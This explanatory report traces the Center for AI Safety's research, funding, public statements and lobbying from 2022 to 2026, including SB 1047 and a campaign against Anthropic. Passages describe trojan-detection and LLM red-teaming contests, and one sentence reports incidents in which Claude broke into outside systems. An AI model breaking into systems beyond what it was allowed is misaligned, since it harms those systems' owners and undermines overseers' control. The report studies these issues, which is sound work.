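# The Center for AI Safety, 2022 to 2026: how its work and priorities changed

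## Founding, money and the effort to build a research field

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS, pronounced "case") is a nonprofit in San Francisco. It studies the risks of artificial intelligence, trains and equips researchers elsewhere, and argues in public for safety standards. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, a computer scientist with a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, founded it with Oliver Zhang in 2022.

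The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) gives its mission on its website as *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*. It sorts the worst of these risks into malicious use, races between developers, failures inside organisations, and AI systems that escape human control. *AISN #28* (2023), its newsletter's review of that year, divides CAIS's work into research, advocacy and field-building, which means bringing people into a subject and giving them what they need to work on it. CAIS said it combined the three because safety requires both research and regulation, and both have to come quickly.

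The weight of the work has moved several times:

- 2022 to early 2023: workshops, competitions, a fellowship for philosophers, and free computing power for safety researchers.
- May 2023: the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence warning about extinction that the heads of leading AI companies signed.
- 2024: a separate lobbying organisation, the CAIS Action Fund, and its campaign for the California bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed.
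- 2025: Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index, two tests of AI systems that CAIS built with the company Scale AI.
- November 2026: the MisAnthropic Statement, a public declaration that the AI developer Anthropic is not a safe AI company.

### Problems for academics to solve

The plan behind CAIS is older than the organisation. In September 2021 Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt released *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which they revised in 2022. The paper is a research agenda for machine learning (ML), the technique of training software on data, and it sorts the open problems into four groups. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when inputs are unusual or someone attacks it. Monitoring means detecting hazards, such as behaviour someone has hidden in a model. Alignment means getting a model to pursue what its makers intend. Systemic safety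 covers hazards in the setting where people use the model, such as weak computer security.

A researcher can work on any of these problems without holding a view about human extinction, as the authors intended. Hendrycks explained in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, that they had written the paper for the ML research community. He argued that the problems needed thousands of people, so the discussion could not stay within effective altruism, the small movement where much of it was then happening. He wanted more than a third of ML researchers to work on safety. In 2022 he and Thomas Woodside published a series of posts called *Pragmatic AI Safety*. In the fifth post, Hendrycks explained the paper's tone more frankly, saying that much of its academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk.

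The series also argues for working this way. Because ML was advancing quickly, safety research had to grow quickly too. Research that still lacks agreed methods can absorb only a few people, while research that makes AI more capable can absorb many but may bring the danger closer. The series therefore favors well-defined problems that ML researchers can study with their existing methods, and work that improves safety without improving general capabilities. CAIS still applies that last condition. Its list of publications, *CAIS AI Safety Research*, rules out research that makes a system safer only by making it more capable overall.

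The plan is weakest where it replaces the real danger with a well-defined problem. Many researchers can compete on a benchmark, a fixed task with a scoring rule, but their progress reduces the risk only to the extent that the task resembles it. The plan also depended on some reticence about extinction, which CAIS abandoned within about a year of its founding.

The Center for AI Safety initially had a much narrower mission. An early version of its *About Us* page, which credits Hendrycks alone as founder, described advocacy as promoting ML safety "in the broader research community". By the end of 2023, the center's advocacy included briefings for governments and articles in the national press.

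### Courses, workshops and prizes

CAIS wrote the curriculum of its ML safety course in the summer of 2022. In 2023 it ran two online cohorts for about 100 students, researchers and engineers, by its own count. Participants had discussion groups, mentoring and a small stipend, and students who found a mentor for safety research could apply for a $2,000 scholarship. In its tax filing for that year, CAIS reported training 291 students, according to Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile on a charity-data site. The larger figure may include people who took the course outside the cohorts. Neither figure shows how many participants went on to do safety research.

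The first big events took place around NeurIPS, a major ML conference, in late 2022. According to the tax filing excerpted in Intellispect's *Center For Artificial Intelligence Safety Inc*, the ML Safety Workshop drew more than 140 papers and hundreds of attendees. CAIS also ran a contest in detecting trojans, which are behaviours planted in a neural network that stay hidden in ordinary use. Entrants had to find trojans that the networks' builders had tried to conceal. Seventy teams made more than 1,200 submissions. At a computer-vision conference the same year, CAIS offered three awards for papers on attacks beyond the tiny image changes that most robustness research had studied.

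The trojan contest is the best evidence for the founding idea. CAIS helped to host it again in 2023, when more than 125 teams made over 3,400 submissions. A clear problem, a score and a prize attracted people with no obligation to CAIS. But some of the growth must have come from a new track on red-teaming large language models, which means searching for inputs that make them misbehave. ChatGPT had been released between the two contests, and interest in such models was rising everywhere.

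CAIS also worked outside computer science. In 2023 it held a three-day meeting for about 20 legal academics, policy researchers and policymakers, some of whom later founded a consortium of legal scholars interested in AI safety. Every researcher who answered the follow-up survey reported leaving with more research ideas. The consortium is stronger evidence that the meeting was useful, since surveys of this kind rarely have negative results.

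### The philosophers

The Philosophy Fellowship brought a dozen academic philosophers to CAIS for seven months in 2023. CAIS reasoned that the basic concepts of AI safety were still vague and that philosophers are practised at clarifying such concepts. The center's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* describes the fellows' task as finding an unclear concept in the safety literature, analysing it, and publishing the result so that technical researchers and decision-makers can use it.

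By the end of the year CAIS counted 21 papers, many of them still drafts, along with three workshops at philosophy conferences, two books and a special issue of the journal *Philosophical Studies*, which received more than 30 submissions. Elliott Thornley wrote on the shutdown problem, the difficulty of designing a capable agent that lets people switch it off. J. Dmitri Gallow examined instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would all seek power to achieve them. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini argued in *AI & Society* that language agents, systems that use a language model to plan and act, reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. This conclusion is awkward for an organisation focused on that risk, and publishing it is a good sign of the fellows' independence.

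The special issue is probably the most lasting product, because it drew in philosophers whom CAIS had not paid. The fellowship was also expensive. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended $1,433,000 for the fellowship, a robustness workshop and the NeurIPS prizes, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*. If all of that had gone to the fellowship, the cost would have been about $119,000 per philosopher, or $68,000 per paper.

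### The compute cluster

Experiments on large models need many specialised chips running together, which most university groups cannot afford. In February 2023 CAIS began giving researchers free access to a computing cluster. It had 256 Nvidia A100 processors, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a support team. The sign-up form, the Center for AI Safety's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, described the offer as primarily for professors because capacity was short. CAIS later closed the form. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster*, CAIS at one stage accepted new outside users only if they already held an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, and they applied by email.

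CAIS published totals for the cluster at the end of 2023 and again in its next annual review, *AISN #45* (2024).

| | November 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers served | about 200 | about 350 |
| Projects | 63 | no figure |
| Papers, cumulative | 32 | 109 |

The number of papers more than tripled while the number of users rose by three-quarters. Part of the difference is due to delay, since a project that starts in one year often produces its paper in the next. The supported papers that CAIS lists include studies by outside groups, such as "The Reversal Curse", which found that a model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A". Several others have Hendrycks and CAIS staff among their authors, and papers by CAIS's own team are not evidence that the field grew.

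In 2023 the cluster cost $2.8 million, against $1.2 million for all other field-building, according to Impala. That is about $44,000 per project.

CAIS's evidence that the research depended on its cluster comes from a user survey. Of the labs that responded, 70% said their project would have been impossible in its current scope without the cluster, and the other 30% said it had significantly sped up their work. CAIS gave no response rate, and the respondents had a strong reason to want the cluster to continue, since they were using an expensive resource for free. A project could also be impossible "in its current scope" and still go ahead, because a group with fewer processors would normally run a smaller version of the study, which might have reached the same finding. In the tax filing, CAIS gave the figure as 70% of researchers rather than 70% of labs that responded, which is a stronger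 claim than the survey supports.

Because demand exceeded capacity, CAIS could have run a better test by comparing the output of applicants it turned away with that of applicants it admitted. Few organisations in the field do this. An audit of 17 AI safety training programmes, summarised on the forum page *AI safety for dummies like me*, found none that had published a comparison group. Free processors very plausibly help academics who have none, but the 70% figure adds little evidence for this.

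### Who paid

In its first calendar year CAIS took in $6.66 million, spent $0.82 million and had five employees, according to the tax filing in Intellispect. Nearly all of the income seems to have come from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, which had transferred at least $6.5 million to CAIS that year. The sum became public in October 2023, when the bankrupt company's managers asked a court to subpoena CAIS for records of the payments and any contracts, as Bloomberg Law reported in *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The managers were tracing assets that had left FTX before the bankruptcy, and their motion did not accuse CAIS of wrongdoing.

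Bankruptcy law lets an estate reclaim some payments of this kind. The forum post *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* says that the general deadline for such claims against FTX's grantees passed in November 2024. It says recipients were probably safe unless the estate had already filed a complaint or they had signed an agreement to extend the deadline. The post covers grantees in general and does not establish whether CAIS had returned any money or reached a settlement by then.

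Open Philanthropy recommended $5,160,000 in November 2022, around the time FTX failed, according to its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*. The $1,433,000 for the fellowship and prizes followed in February 2023, and another $4,025,729 in April, recorded in Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*. Good Ventures is the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's recommendations. The last award, $1,866,559, came in October 2023. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* describes it as an "exit grant" meant to cover about one year of operations, and gives no reason for the exit. The four awards total $12,485,288.

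CAIS did not shrink after losing its main backer. According to Impala's profile, its 2024 revenue was about $10.2 million, its budget was about $7.2 million, and no single funder supplied half of the revenue. The profile also lists Good Ventures among the grantors of 2025, without an amount, so the break may not have been complete. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a compilation of grantmakers' tax filings, shows a wider mix of donors: $2.5 million over two years through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, $360,869 from Georgetown University as a share of a research grant, and $333,333 from OpenAI's nonprofit for safety research. The OpenAI grant is notable because CAIS later campaigned against one of OpenAI's main competitors, but at roughly 3% of a year's revenue, it is too small to show that CAIS depended on the company.

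### Field-building from 2024 to 2026

CAIS continued field-building after lobbying and benchmarks became the most visible parts of its work, but the audience changed. In December 2024, Taylor & Francis published *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a textbook that CAIS had expected to appear early that year. It draws on safety engineering, economics and philosophy, and requires no background in ML. The accompanying online course had 240 participants in 2024. CAIS now advertises it as "training 1000+ future AI safety leaders" and offers another introductory course on Coursera. The 2022 curriculum was for people who might write ML papers, while the newer courses also suit future officials, lawyers and managers.

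SafeBench, a competition that CAIS set up in 2024 with money from Schmidt Sciences, stayed closer to the original plan. Its categories were robustness, monitoring, alignment and safety applications, almost exactly the four problems of 2021. It offered $250,000 for new AI safety benchmarks, in three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000, and 120 researchers had registered by the end of 2024. That December, CAIS also ran a NeurIPS workshop on the safety of AI agents, which accepted 34 of 51 submissions. The 2022 workshop had drawn far more papers, though on a much broader subject. Attendance at CAIS's conference socials also fell, from roughly 300 at each of two events in 2023 to a little over 200 in total at two events in 2024.

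The AI Safety Newsletter's readership tripled in 2024 to more than 24,000 subscribers. CAIS has since launched AI Frontiers, a magazine that publishes essays by outside writers. Both publications reach people who follow AI policy but may never do research.

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* now lists the Philosophy Fellowship as a past project. CAIS's current fellowship, the AI and Society Fellowship, lasts three months instead of seven. It covers the effect of advanced AI on society and the institutions and policies that could help societies respond, which is much closer to CAIS's political work than the Philosophy Fellowship's analysis of concepts was. CAIS still lists the compute cluster and SafeBench as active, but this is weak evidence that they are, because the same list invites people to submit questions for Humanity's Last Exam, whose results CAIS published in January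 2025. The firm numbers for the cluster stop at the end of 2024, when its yearly output of papers was still rising.

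## Public statements, from the extinction warning of 2023 to the campaign against Anthropic

On 30 May 2023, CAIS published its best-known work, the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. It opens "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposes no policy and does not explain how extinction might happen. More than 350 researchers, executives and engineers had signed it by the day of release, and Time later reported more than 500 signatories.

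Such a statement works because it proposes no remedy, so people who would never agree on one can still sign a sentence about how much the problem matters. It persuades readers mainly through its list of signatories. CAIS used the method again in November 2026, against Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed the 2023 statement.

### Twenty-two words

David Krueger, then an AI researcher at the University of Cambridge, came up with the idea of a single-sentence statement. Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that CAIS first showed the text to a few prominent experts. One of them was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. The text then reached the large AI companies, where some employees signed it. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*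 (2023), CAIS confirmed every signature by email or personal contact.

Hendrycks told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who shared a general worry but disagreed about specific risks and what to do about them. He said that a menu of 30 interventions would have diluted the message. In the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, CAIS wrote that experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many were concerned. A researcher who keeps quiet for fear of looking like a crank may be less afraid once everyone can see that several hundred colleagues have signed. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had so far expressed such concerns only in private.

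Two months earlier, in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI, had published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for six months. More than 1,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, but few of them worked at the leading labs. Goudarzi (2023) compared the letter with the CAIS statement in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The two drew different signatories because only the letter asked the labs to pause work. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic could all sign the CAIS statement and keep building AI.

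Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, both signed. The third winner, Yann LeCun, then in charge of AI research at Meta, did not, and neither did Meta's other leaders. The remaining signatories came from well outside the industry and included Bill Gates, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the Harvard lawyer Laurence Tribe, a US congressman, professors at Chinese universities, and specialists in pandemics and nuclear weapons.

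### How far the warning travelled

Politicians responded quickly. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that the government was looking at it "very carefully". When reporters asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about it, she called AI one of the most powerful technologies of the time and said its risks had to be dealt with before its opportunities could be seized. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, read out the whole one-sentence statement in her annual State of the Union speech. The Italian mailing-list post *La Presidente von der Leyen e il "rischio di estinzione da IA"* reproduces the passage. She also proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel, as ANSA (2023) reported.

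Senior officials noticed the warning, but only von der Leyen repeated its claim about extinction. Sunak and Jean-Pierre gave answers that would have fit almost any warning about AI.

When it released the statement, CAIS said it hoped to bring extinction risk further into acceptable public debate, and supporters soon credited the statement with doing so. Its effect is hard to separate from that of other events that spring. ChatGPT had already made AI widely discussed, the pause letter had made headlines in March, and Hinton had resigned in May. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden to discuss regulation, and Altman had told a Senate subcommittee that the technology could "go quite wrong". CAIS's own press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future, so many people were worried before the statement appeared. The statement's more specific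 contribution was to give politicians a short text to quote, signed by famous people. Von der Leyen introduced it as the words of "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts", which suggests that the signatories mattered to her at least as much as the argument.

### The objections of 2023

Some critics thought the statement drew attention to the wrong harms. Human Rights Watch and others argued that scientists should deal with the known risks of AI, such as biased or incorrect output, instead of speculating about future ones. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the social harms of AI, objected to hearing about dangerous AI agents from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". On this view, calling AI a threat to humanity also flattered the companies by making their error-prone chatbots sound far more capable. Gebru and the philosopher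 Émile Torres also suggested that the warning was motivated by a group of futurist ideologies, which they call TESCREAL and consider influential in Silicon Valley.

Hendrycks replied that society can manage several risks at once. "It's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and,'" he wrote in a tweet quoted in a CNN report that WRAL TechWire carried. He added that it would be reckless either to attend only to present harms or to ignore them. His reply is right in principle, but the critics were talking about attention, which is limited. A minister who spends a meeting on extinction has less time for discrimination by hiring software. Von der Leyen's speech is a single example, but it slightly supports Hendrycks, since she quoted the warning just after praising Europe's new laws on digital rights.

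Other critics suspected that the companies wanted regulation for their own benefit. Matteo Wong's article in The Atlantic was headlined "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy". A columnist in the Telegraph argued that large companies can absorb the cost of complying with heavy regulation, while the same cost can put a new entrant out of business, so established firms have reason to welcome such rules. Critics could point to Altman, who had supported government licences for makers of the most advanced models. A week before the statement, he and two colleagues had also proposed an international body to oversee the technology.

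Defenders pointed out that most of the signatories were academics, who gain nothing from barriers to entry. A sceptical reader on one forum answered that academics benefit too, because signing a warning about a distant catastrophe excuses them from changing their present work. Regulatory capture is an implausible explanation for the whole list, but a much more plausible one for the handful of executives who drew most of the press coverage. Their signatures did not commit them to any particular rule, and the public could infer very little from them about how the executives would behave when a legislator proposed one.

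### Advising the companies

Hendrycks worked with an AI developer after the statement. When reports emerged in 2023 that Musk would start an AI company, CAIS's newsletter warned that another competitor would leave developers less time and attention for safety. Hendrycks then emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior employee at the new company, xAI, with a question about the company, according to Time. Soon afterwards he became its safety adviser, VentureBeat reported. He took a symbolic salary of $1 and no equity, and held the role independently, according to SCAI's contributor profile *Dan Hendrycks* (2025).

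In November 2024 he also became an adviser to Scale AI, a company then valued at $14 billion that labels training data for its customers' models. *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) quoted him explaining that he and the company were already collaborating on research and evaluation. He later advised Meta as well.

There is a reasonable case for such posts, since an adviser may be able to influence a company's safety practices before it makes decisions. The $1 salary also removed the most obvious financial conflict at xAI. But the company gained an association with a well-known safety researcher, and an unpaid adviser can still be reluctant to criticise people he works with.

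Hendrycks stopped advising AI companies on 18 November 2026, the day CAIS published its statement against Anthropic. xAI and Meta both compete with Anthropic, so an adviser to either would have had a conflict of interest in leading a public campaign against it. Leaving ended that conflict, but CAIS must have prepared the campaign while he was still an adviser.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has always presented itself as the AI company most concerned with safety. Until the autumn of 2026, departing researchers had directed most of their public criticism at OpenAI. That September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but were still "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed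 no rival would be as careful. Fortune (2026) reported his resignation while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The new statement appeared one day before the listing. *The MisAnthropic Statement* has 69 words in three sentences, about three times the length of its predecessor, and it names a target. Its signatories declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject what they see as a reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) described itself as joining a coalition, but the statement's website gives CAIS email addresses for all enquiries, and six days later Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #86* that CAIS had led the effort. By then more than 1,000 people had signed.

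The signatories range from campaigners for a halt to AI development, such as Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, to Guillaume Verdon, founder of the e/acc movement, whose members want AI built as fast as possible. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, signed alongside the head of the Authors Guild and three winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything," Hendrycks said, as quoted in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (Constantin, 2026).

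At least nine people signed both the 2023 and 2026 statements, including Tribe, McKibben, Babuschkin and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The 2026 signatories include Krueger, who had proposed the one-sentence format, and Torres, who had attacked the 2023 statement. The roughly 90 names displayed on the website do not include Hinton, Bengio or any current executive of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

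The 2023 signatories agreed that AI posed a risk of extinction but did not specify a remedy. Those who signed in 2026 cannot all have agreed about that risk, since Verdon and Elmore hold nearly opposite views of it. They agreed on a narrower point, that they would not give Anthropic the trust it asks for. This made the coalition broad, but it also makes the 1,000 signatures weaker evidence about AI risk than the 350 of 2023.

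### Three charges against Anthropic

CAIS's first charge is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while offering it to investors as a core advantage. The charge is accurate if the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is right about Anthropic's S-1, the filing a company makes before it sells shares to the American public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he read the filing closely and concluded that "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, is the core of the business plan. He also found that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

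It is less clear whether the filing hides the danger from investors. It contains many warnings, as the CBS News headline *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* shows. But Mowshowitz found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats aligning AI mostly as routine engineering, and that Anthropic plays down its own willingness to pay for safety.

The second charge is that Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will apply as its models become more dangerous. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause whether or not its competitors did. The argument for the change was that a company that paused alone would fall behind while doing little to reduce the overall risk. Amodei has defended the new policy and has not denied that it removed these commitments.

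The word "quietly" in the statement is harder to defend, because the press covered the change at the time and it drew criticism from more than one side. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, said that the policy had always concentrated on future catastrophes at the expense of present harms, and that Anthropic was now dropping a "veneer of safety". CAIS's complaint about branding has better support. In September 2026, after Coxon's resignation, Anthropic cited the policy in its own defence. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* described it as a policy that determines when to slow development, although seven months earlier the company had removed its promise to slow down on its own.

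The record on the third charge, lobbying, is mixed. Lansing (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill that the CAIS Action Fund had co-sponsored, and later endorsed SB 53, a far weaker law. "Opposed" oversimplifies Anthropic's position on SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes, and after legislators amended the bill, Amodei wrote to the governor in August 2024 that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. That history does support the claim that Anthropic worked to soften the bill. Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

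The more damaging evidence is a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to several congressional offices and that was leaked in October 2026. The draft would have overridden much state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger than a rival federal proposal in some respects and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft turned ideas the company had promoted for months into legislative text and left out some things it wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that people who circulate a bill are asking for what is in it. A company that wanted no regulation would hardly have drafted a safety bill, but CAIS can fairly call a bill that overrides stricter state laws self-serving.

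### Amodei's defence

Amodei had answered most of this in October, a few weeks before the statement appeared, in a long reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin had published a list of nine actions that he thought inconsistent with Anthropic's mission, including $500 billion of deals for computing power, the weaker scaling policy and the draft bill.

He said that much of what Calvin criticised follows from a strategy Anthropic has held for years, which he calls the "race to the top". The idea is that a company that shows how to build powerful AI responsibly puts pressure on the rest of the industry to match it, and far more pressure if it is at the frontier. To stay there, it needs chips, money and the best models. He therefore sees spending on computing power as ordinary business, and thinks the changes to the scaling policy gave Anthropic flexibility it needed. He conceded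 that Anthropic could have better handled the draft bill and a letter to Congress that had blamed misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals for incidents in which Claude broke into outside systems.

He countered Calvin's list with his own list of steps that made the world safer and cost Anthropic money. The company filters its models heavily for dangerous biology, delayed the release of its Mythos model, does not sell to companies based in China, and has given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. These steps are difficult to explain if safety is only branding. Mowshowitz accepts that they were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them.

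The disagreement is about whether a careful company at the frontier improves its rivals' conduct faster than it speeds up the race. The February change is awkward for Amodei's argument. If the race to the top had worked as he describes, other developers should have matched Anthropic's promise to pause, and keeping it would have put Anthropic at little disadvantage. Anthropic dropped the promise because other developers had not matched it. Amodei could answer that the strategy has worked elsewhere, for example in state legislation, and that a company that had paused and fallen behind would now have no influence.

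Some signatories have made a more careful case than fits in the 69-word statement. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, admits he has no confident answer on whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely. But he holds that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it, and he thinks Amodei is failing at this. In 2023 Amodei signed a sentence that listed extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. When the journalist Anderson Cooper asked him in September 2026 whether AI could kill all humans, he changed the subject to Coxon's resignation, by Soares's account, and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was not all that high.

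Neither Soares's argument nor CAIS's three charges shows that Anthropic is more dangerous than its competitors, and the statement's preface says that those competitors are racing too. Asked why she singles out Anthropic if other AI companies are worse, Elmore answers in *Anthropic delenda est* that Anthropic does the same harm as the others, and further harm by persuading people that superintelligence can be built safely so long as Anthropic builds it. This is a coherent reason for targeting Anthropic, but the statement does not address the risk that rivals will publish less about their own dangers if the company that publishes the most attracts the largest campaign.

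The statement did not appear to deter investors. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, in the largest public offering on record. The statement came only a day before the sale, so most buyers had probably already decided.

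## Lobbying and legislation, from SB 1047 to the call for a pause

CAIS is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but it may not make lobbying a substantial part of its work. A charity can choose a fixed spending limit instead of that vague test, but the limit never exceeds $1 million a year. Charities that want to lobby on a larger scale therefore set up a second organization under section 501(c)(4), which can lobby without limit and keep its donors' names private, but cannot offer them the deduction. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* argues that this privacy matters little for ordinary advocacy and much more once the money reaches election campaigns.

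CAIS formed a second organization, the CAIS Action Fund, in July 2023, and the Fund registered to lobby the federal government that September. It had two employees and took in $718,870 in its first months, according to Cause IQ, a database of nonprofit tax filings. The Fund launched publicly in July 2024 at an event in Washington for more than 100 guests. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, and Representative French Hill, a Republican, gave the main speeches.

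The Fund's first federal campaigns sought money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that housed the new US AI Safety Institute. The Fund co-led a letter in which more than 80 organisations asked Congress to fully fund NIST's AI work. It also organised a bipartisan letter seeking $10 million for the institute. The Center for AI Safety counts the $10 million as a success, though with so many organisations asking for NIST funding, nobody can say how much the Fund's effort added. Companies could easily support these requests because, unlike the Fund's campaign in California, they put no duties on AI developers.

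### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, a bill's "sponsor" is an outside group that proposes the bill or helps to write it, supplies witnesses and organises support. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice. The Fund's senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, who later wrote the list of complaints that Amodei answered in 2026, published the campaign's explanation of the August amendments. The Fund and its allies gathered endorsements from unions, academics and more than 120 employees of leading AI companies, and over 4,000 supporters called the governor's office in September.

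The bill applied only to very large models. In the August text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a model counted if training it took both more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million worth of computing at market prices. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in its analysis of the bill, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of that computing power.

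Suppose that computing costs $1.20 per 10^18 operations. A developer who trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations spends $132 million and has to comply. A developer who stops at 0.9 × 10^26 spends $108 million, which is above the cost threshold, but doesn't have to comply because the model used fewer than 10^26 operations. Falling prices could also exempt a model. At $0.80 per 10^18 operations, the first model would cost only $88 million to train, and its developer would have no duties under the law, although the model would be just as capable. A state agency could adjust the operations threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could change the $100 million threshold, apart from a yearly adjustment for inflation.

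SB 1047 was about "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

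Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm and under what conditions it would shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause such harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. After release, the developer had to undergo a yearly outside audit, provide a yearly compliance statement signed by a senior executive, and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

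The shutdown requirement alarmed many programmers, who feared that every copy of a model would need a kill switch. The amended bill applied it only to the training run and to copies that the developer controlled. The bill also required companies that rented out large computing clusters to be able to cut off a customer's training run and to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

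Only the attorney general could enforce these duties in court. If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the training computation, and 30% for a later violation. For the $132 million model, those limits would be $13.2 million and $39.6 million. Companies could not punish employees, contractors or unpaid advisers for telling the state about concerns over critical harm, even if the company had broken no law.

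### How the bill changed

Wiener amended the bill repeatedly. The largest changes came on 15 August, after months of negotiation with industry.

| | June 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's standard | reasonable assurance | reasonable care |
| Regulator | a new Frontier Model Division | an existing state agency, under a nine-member board |
| Civil penalties | possible for any violation | only after harm or an imminent threat |
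| Fine-tuning that makes someone a developer | 3 × 10^25 operations | the same, and more than $10 million |
| Outside audits | from 2028, with a certificate needed for release | yearly from 2026, no certificate |
| Safety protocol | sent to the regulator | published with redactions |

The change in the first row mattered most. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that "reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law. It compares a developer's conduct with what a sensible developer would have done. To critics, "reasonable assurance" had sounded like a guarantee about a technology whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. The change in the last row made the bill stricter, since under the June text the public would not have seen the protocols at all.

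Under the August text, the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a violation before any harm had occurred. Anthropic (2024) listed this power among its remaining concerns. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, incorrectly wrote that the attorney general could now seek a court order only after a catastrophic event.

### Objections and replies

The California Chamber of Commerce found a flaw in an early version of SB 1047. Developers could get an exemption by showing that a model had no hazardous capabilities, but they had to show this before training, when there was no model to test. The committee agreed and removed the exemption.

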